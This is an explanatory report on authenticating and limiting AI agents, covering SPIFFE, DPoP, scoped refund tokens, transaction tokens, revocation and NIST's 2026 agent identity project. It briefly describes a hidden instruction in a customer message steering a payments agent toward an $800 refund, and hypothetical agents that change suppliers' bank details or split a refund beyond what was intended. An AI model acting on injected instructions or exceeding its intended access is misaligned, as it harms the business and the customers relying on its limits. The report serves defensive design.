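SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives a running program its own name and a short-lived signed document that proves it. SPIRE, the software that usually issues these documents, first checks facts such as which machine the program runs on and which system account started it. The program then renews its document automatically, so nobody has to paste a permanent secret into its settings. A payment system can then distinguish a refund agent from a nightly backup, which it could not do if both used the same API key.

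Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE as one way to identify and authenticate agents. SPIFFE identifies the program but not the instructions the model is following, so an agent that a customer has tricked still has a valid identity. If one program runs agents for ten teams, those agents may all share an identity unless the company separates them.

SPIFFE also doesn't record who is responsible for the agent, which is what a register is for. Microsoft's Entra gives an agent an identity and a human sponsor, and Okta offers a similar register in its own directory. An Enterprise Security Tech article on government guidance quotes the advice that every agent should have a human owner and that somebody should sign off on which systems it can access and which risks it may take. This goes further than putting a name in a directory, because the owner has to know what she is approving.

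A register is no help with agents that nobody has entered in it. If Karim installs an agent on his laptop and signs in as himself, the agent's requests reach the payment system as Karim's. NIST suggests running such local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, so that they can execute code without access to everything else on the machine.

### A short-lived token tied to its holder

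A service accepts an ordinary bearer token from whoever sends it. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties the token to a secret key that stays with the agent:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public one to the authorization server.
2. The server issues an access token that contains a fingerprint of the public key and expires in, say, five minutes.
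3. With every request, the agent sends a small proof signed with the private key. The proof includes the time, a unique number, the type of request and the address of the service.
4. The payment system checks that the key behind the signature matches the fingerprint in the token.

DPoP ties a token to a private key, so someone who copies only the token from a log can't use it. In the Salesloft Drift incident, the intruders used stolen tokens directly. DPoP would have stopped them if Salesforce had required it and the private keys had been stored out of their reach, but they could have taken any keys stored beside the tokens.

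The signed proof does not cover the contents of the request, so DPoP cannot distinguish an $80 refund from an $800 one. DPoP also does not protect against somebody who controls the agent, because the agent will sign whatever it sends. A five-minute token lifetime doesn't help much in that case either, since the agent can keep requesting new tokens until somebody withdraws its access.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens. The guidelines cover tokens in general, and Booth and colleagues had already planned to apply the draft to agents.

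### Permission for one refund

An OAuth scope is usually a short label such as "refunds.write", which lets the agent refund any order for any amount. Rich Authorization Requests let an application describe the permission it wants in more detail. For Anna's refund, the help desk agent could send:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "customer_refund",
      "actions": ["create"],
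      "identifier": "order-58213",
      "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "80.00" },
      "pay_to": "original_card"
    }
  ]
}
```

The standard requires the "type" field and defines a few other common fields, including "actions" and "identifier". The shop has to define the rest and decide what each value means. Its authorization server compares the request with Karim's rights and the shop's refund rules, then issues a token that carries the same details.

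The payment system has to check those details against the refund the agent requests. If it checks only that the token is genuine, the agent can still refund a different order. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent designs, describes the same problem with email. A user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service then validates the credential correctly and delivers the summary to Bob.

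They express the requirement using two sets, where *P* contains the effects that the user approved and *E* contains the effects that the credentials and checks allow in practice. The restrictions still hold only if *E* ⊆ *P*. With the detailed token and a payment system that enforces it, *E* contains one refund of $80. With "refunds.write", *E* contains every refund the shop could pay, even though Karim approved only one.

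Nothing in the token stops the agent from sending the same refund twice in the five minutes before the token expires, so the payment system also needs a record of what it has already paid. The token also doesn't show that Anna's grinder was cracked.

Zhou and Zhang also describe SUDP, a research design in which the agent never holds the credential. The user approves a description of one operation, and a separate program checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation. This keeps a misled agent from using the credential for anything else, though the user still has to approve the right operation.

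### Limits that survive a hand-over

The help desk agent may pass the refund to a payments agent, which calls a fraud-checking service and then the payment system. If the payments agent uses its own broad credential, the payment system receives a request from a trusted agent and has no record of the $80 limit.

Under the Transaction Tokens draft, a service inside the shop exchanges the incoming access token for a short-lived signed token that describes the transaction, which can include who started it, which order it concerns and how much the agent may refund. Each program passes the token on, and altering it invalidates the signature. If a hidden instruction in Anna's message leads the payments agent to request an $800 refund, the payment system can compare that with the $80 limit in the token and refuse. NIST describes the aim as keeping the original limits, or narrower ones, each time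 one person or agent delegates to another.

The draft is for systems within one trust domain, roughly those that a single company controls or has agreed to trust, so it would not by itself extend the limits to a courier's agent that collects the broken grinder. Every program along the way also has to check the token, because an agent could get around the limit through a payment system that accepts requests without one.

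A transaction token also can't keep a running total. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two other agents, each allowed to buy one. Both do so, and the company has bought two items even though neither agent exceeded its limit. To prevent this, the purchasing system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in one indivisible step, so that nothing is left for the second agent to buy.

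### Connections through the identity provider

The help desk and the payment system may be separate applications from different vendors. If Karim connects them by clicking "allow", the identity provider's log may have no record of the connection. Cross App Access, Okta's name for the method in the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant draft, changes who issues the permission:

1. Karim signs in to the help desk through the shop's identity provider.
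2. The help desk application asks the identity provider for permission to reach the payment application on his behalf, using a form of token exchange.
3. The identity provider applies the shop's policy. It either refuses or returns a short-lived signed statement that names Karim, the help desk application and the payment application.
4. The help desk application presents the statement to the payment application's authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token.

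An administrator can now see the connection and block it for everyone in one place. Karim no longer gets a consent screen, which he might have accepted without reading. But the administrator's policy can be too broad. If she allows the connection for the whole support team, even the agents of members who never handle refunds get it.

A company can see the connection through its identity provider, but not the individual refunds. The payment application still controls how much the resulting token allows, so a company can route every grant through its identity provider and still give agents far more access than they need. The method works only if both applications support it and trust the same provider. It would not help with an agent that Anna uses to contact the shop, because she isn't in the shop's employee directory.

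The Model Context Protocol has an optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, that applies this method to connections between agents and tools. An employee signs in once, and her agent can then reach the tool servers the company has approved. The protocol's ordinary authorization already uses OAuth, but Zhou and Zhang describe its scopes as coarse-grained. The extension gives the company more control over which servers an agent can reach, but limiting each action requires something like Rich Authorization Requests.

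### Stopping an agent that is already at work

Suppose the shop discovers at 10:00 that the agent is paying refunds on the wrong orders. An administrator disables the agent's identity, so it can't get new tokens. A five-minute token issued at 9:58 may still work until 10:03, and a one-hour token until 10:58. Any API key the agent found in a configuration file keeps working until somebody cancels it separately.

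The payment system can stop issuing the agent's refunds sooner if it checks with the authorization server before each one, or if it receives a notice that the agent has lost access. Shared Signals is a set of specifications for sending such notices between companies' systems. An identity provider that supports them can report a disabled account within seconds, but the payment system has to accept the notice and act on it.

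Ending the agent's access may not end what it has started. Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has got, which for the shop's refunds would mean:

| State of the refund at 10:00 | Effect of ending the agent's access | What the shop still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not requested it | Blocks it once the token stops working | Nothing |
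| The payment system has it in a queue | None | Cancel the refund in the payment system |
| The request timed out and the result is unknown | Blocks another attempt | Find out whether the customer received the money |
| The customer has the money | None | Decide whether to ask for it back |

For the third refund, the shop should count the $80 as spent until it knows otherwise. If it assumes the refund failed, it may pay Anna twice or let another agent use money that has already gone to her.

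Data is harder to recover than money. Zhou and Zhang say that once somebody has received information, a company cannot recall it by revoking access. But Atsign, which makes security software, claims in a comment under NIST's August post that its own revocation applies to data already delivered. Keeping delivered data encrypted could stop the recipient from opening it again, but could not remove what the recipient has already read or copied.

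Large companies also have to find everything the agent can reach. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, who warned that isolating one machine might not contain an agent with access to several tools and services. The workshop report lists credential revocation among the areas that need more work. A company could prepare by listing each agent's credentials and practising how to cancel them all.

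### Agents whose owner has left

An agent with its own identity keeps working when its owner leaves the company. This helps colleagues who depend on it, but there may be nobody left to notice when it goes wrong or to decide that the company no longer needs it.

Microsoft's automatic transfer of sponsorship keeps a named sponsor on record. But the new sponsor may not know why an agent has its access, and if she approves everything to be safe, the transfer does not narrow any agent's access.

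It is better for the agent's access to expire on a fixed date unless its current owner renews it. When deciding, the owner should see a list of the permissions the agent has used since the last renewal. If she doesn't answer, or there is no owner, the company can disable the agent without deleting it. A colleague who still needs the agent will complain, and an administrator can restore it in a minute. Some agents run only at the end of the year, so the company should wait longer than a month or two before deleting anything.

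Temporary rights need less attention because they expire on their own. AWS advises its customers to cap every agent's permissions and to grant powerful rights only when needed, with automatic revocation afterwards. An administrator right that has already expired does not have to be revoked when the agent's owner leaves.

A shared agent can have several sources of authority. VERA, a design in Zhou and Zhang's survey, records who delegated access to whom and keeps a shared agent running while at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. If Karim leaves but his colleague Leila has also authorised the agent, her team can keep using it. The company would still have to remove anything that only Karim was entitled to see, and check for accounts the agent created while he was there.

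### Valid access for an unintended purpose

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that uses an old service account with broad permissions. The agent reads email, matches stock codes and raises orders. While running a routine to fix data, it also changes suppliers' bank details, which nobody intended but the account's permissions allow. The finance system approves the changes automatically.

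A fairly simple remedy in that case would have been for the company to withhold the right to edit bank details, which the agent did not need for its work. The reconciliation agent that looked up wealthy customers' profiles also had access it did not need.

A remedy is harder to find when the agent needs the access for its proper work. Suppose an accounts agent reads customers' payment histories to match incoming payments with invoices. A sales manager who is allowed to use the agent asks it which customers would accept a price increase. The agent picks out those who always pay on time and never question a bill, and recommends charging them more. It has its own identity, a short-lived token tied to its key, and read-only access to the records it needs. Every control in the table at the start would allow the request, although the company never decided to use payment histories to set prices.

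One reader of NIST's post commented that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Most access control has this limit, but an accounts clerk might have questioned the manager's request.

Software can enforce some limits on what an agent uses data for. The shop could build a tool that returns only the invoices that might match a particular payment, so that the agent never sees a customer's whole history. It could also track where data goes after the agent has read it, which Zhou and Zhang call information-flow control. Two of the systems they describe, CaMeL and Fides, attach restrictions to data and check them before the agent passes the data to another tool. A label such as "reconciliation only" could then keep payment histories out of an answer to the sales team. But someone has to think of the label in advance, and a restriction that is too strict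 will also block useful answers.

### Plans and approvals that change

A company normally grants an agent access before the agent has worked out how to do the task. Zhou and Zhang see this as a basic problem, because two ways of reaching the same goal can require very different permissions.

In their main example, an agent has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to Alice. It could process those records on the company's own systems. It could also retrieve a larger set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. Suppose both plans would produce an equally good report, and the agent's current permissions are

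*G* = {read approved records, send the report to Alice}.

The first plan needs only those two permissions, so its set *A* satisfies *A* ⊆ *G*. The second also needs permission to read the larger data set and disclose it to the outside service. If the agent presents only the second plan, an administrator can follow least privilege by granting exactly what that plan needs and still grant more than the task required.

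Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look for a plan that fits its existing permissions before it asks for more. They also suggest allowing limited exploration at the start, after which the agent can propose a plan and separately request any missing access. This seems sensible for purchasing, where an agent could compare suppliers without permission to order from them. It works less well when the exploration exposes sensitive data, as it might if the agent had to open salary records to find out which ones it needed.

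The agent also has to distinguish useful information from permission. It may rely on a company directory for Alice's email address, but a line in a document that reads "also send this to Bob" doesn't authorize it to share the information with Bob. A language model receives both the address and the instruction as text. If a token names Alice as the only recipient, a mail service that checks the token would block the email to Bob. The agent could still follow other bad advice in the document within its permissions.

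Approval can also outlast the conditions that justified it. Suppose a manager approves a $300 refund at 9:00 and the agent puts it in a queue. At 9:20 the customer's bank reverses the original payment because the customer complained to the bank as well. At 9:30 the payment system processes the refund, and the customer gets her money twice. The manager's approval was genuine and correct at 9:00, but the payment system needed to check the order again just before it paid.

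Retries cause a related problem. Payment systems commonly give each operation an identifier, so that they can recognise a second attempt as a duplicate if the first times out. Ordinary programs repeat the same request with the same identifier. An agent may try something else instead, such as replacing a $300 refund that timed out with two refunds of $150 or a $300 voucher. Zhou and Zhang note that the new requests may no longer match the old identifier, so the usual protection against duplicates would fail. A limit on the total that the shop can return for each order would catch the two smaller refunds, and also the voucher if the shop counts vouchers towards it.

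Tools can also change after a company approves them. A company may approve a document-conversion tool that runs on its own computers, and the vendor may later have it send files to an outside service. The tool's name and settings can stay the same, so the agent's permission to use it remains valid even though using it now sends files outside the company. Zhou and Zhang propose that every tool carry a description of the data it can send, the recipients and the changes it can make, which the company would check again after each update. The company would still be relying on the person or program that wrote the description to get it right.

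### Whether agents need a new model of identity

Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who wrote NIST's August post, think companies should build on existing standards. They see shared credentials, permanent keys and excessive access as old problems that agents make worse. They say companies can already issue short-lived, narrowly limited tokens, and they expect newer specifications to fill many of the gaps. They concede that consumers' own agents are a harder problem, because a business has little control over how such an agent identifies itself.

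Other specialists, including Otsuka and colleagues, want to design a new system from scratch, and several readers of the NIST post made similar arguments. Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, objects that existing systems make everybody depend on the organisation that runs an agent. If a supplier's agent contacts the shop, the shop must trust the supplier's administrators, its key management and its other systems. If that agent then uses a third company's agent, the shop must trust that company too. Hushmesh wants cryptographic links that would let the shop verify these dependencies for itself.

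Some proposals fall between the two positions. In *NIST and AI agents*, DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) set out the view of 1Password, which sells password and access management. They treat agent identity as separate problems, including identification, enrolment and authentication, and are developing a new architecture that they want to keep compatible with existing systems.

According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Galluzzo told a conference in 2026 that the specialists who answered NIST's request for comments were divided between evolutionary and revolutionary approaches, with more favouring the evolutionary. This is useful evidence of opinion in the field, but NIST had asked how to apply existing standards, which may have attracted people who favour them. Many respondents also sell products based on one approach or the other.

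NIST has the better argument in the case of Karim's refund, because existing standards can identify the agent, limit it to one refund and make a stolen token much less useful. Hushmesh's objection is stronger when agents cross company boundaries, where South also expects existing methods to be inadequate.

Neither position settles the case of the accounts agent. A new kind of identifier might prove beyond doubt which agent read the payment histories, who operated it and who had delegated access to it, but it would not show whether the company wanted the agent to use those histories for pricing. Nor would it solve the problem of the refund whose approval had become outdated. Under any system of identity, a company would still have to decide what an agent may do and check that decision at the right moment.

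### The NIST project

NIST began its work on agent identity with the February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues. They proposed a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds demonstrations with commercial products. The standards under consideration included OAuth, SPIFFE, SCIM and the Model Context Protocol. The paper suggested three uses of agents that the project might study:

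- helping staff with everyday work, such as managing calendars and writing policy documents;
- analysing security information and taking or recommending action;
- developing and deploying software.

None of these is procurement or customer service. The paper covers provisioning only partly, since it considers SCIM as a way to manage agents' own identities but doesn't discuss agents that open accounts for employees. A company could apply much of the advice to a purchasing agent, but would have to work out spending limits and suppliers' access itself.

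The paper also left out external agents from untrusted sources, such as a customer's own shopping agent or a supplier's sales agent, because companies have less control over them. It said a later stage might cover public-facing agents. NIST has since widened its plans. Galluzzo said at the same conference that the project would look at consumer uses as well as those inside companies.

NIST took comments from 5 February to 2 April. Galluzzo said it received around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached. In the description of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk scheduled for 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses and still calls the NCCoE project "planned".

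*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. Booth wrote it with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE, and Biometric Update summarises the principles in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should take part when the stakes are high. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log that the agent cannot alter.

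NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten principles. This narrows the dispute somewhat, because the leading supporters of existing standards agree that those standards need more work. The principles will guide the NCCoE's demonstrations, and NIST plans to finish with a practice guide containing example systems and instructions for building them.

The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". The NCCoE has published a summary of the responses and opened an online resource hub, and it now accepts feedback continuously. The page uses "SI agents", short for "super intelligence" agents, for the same kind of software that the February concept paper called "AI agents". The change follows a 2026 executive order that tells federal agencies to use the new term in official communications,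 according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.
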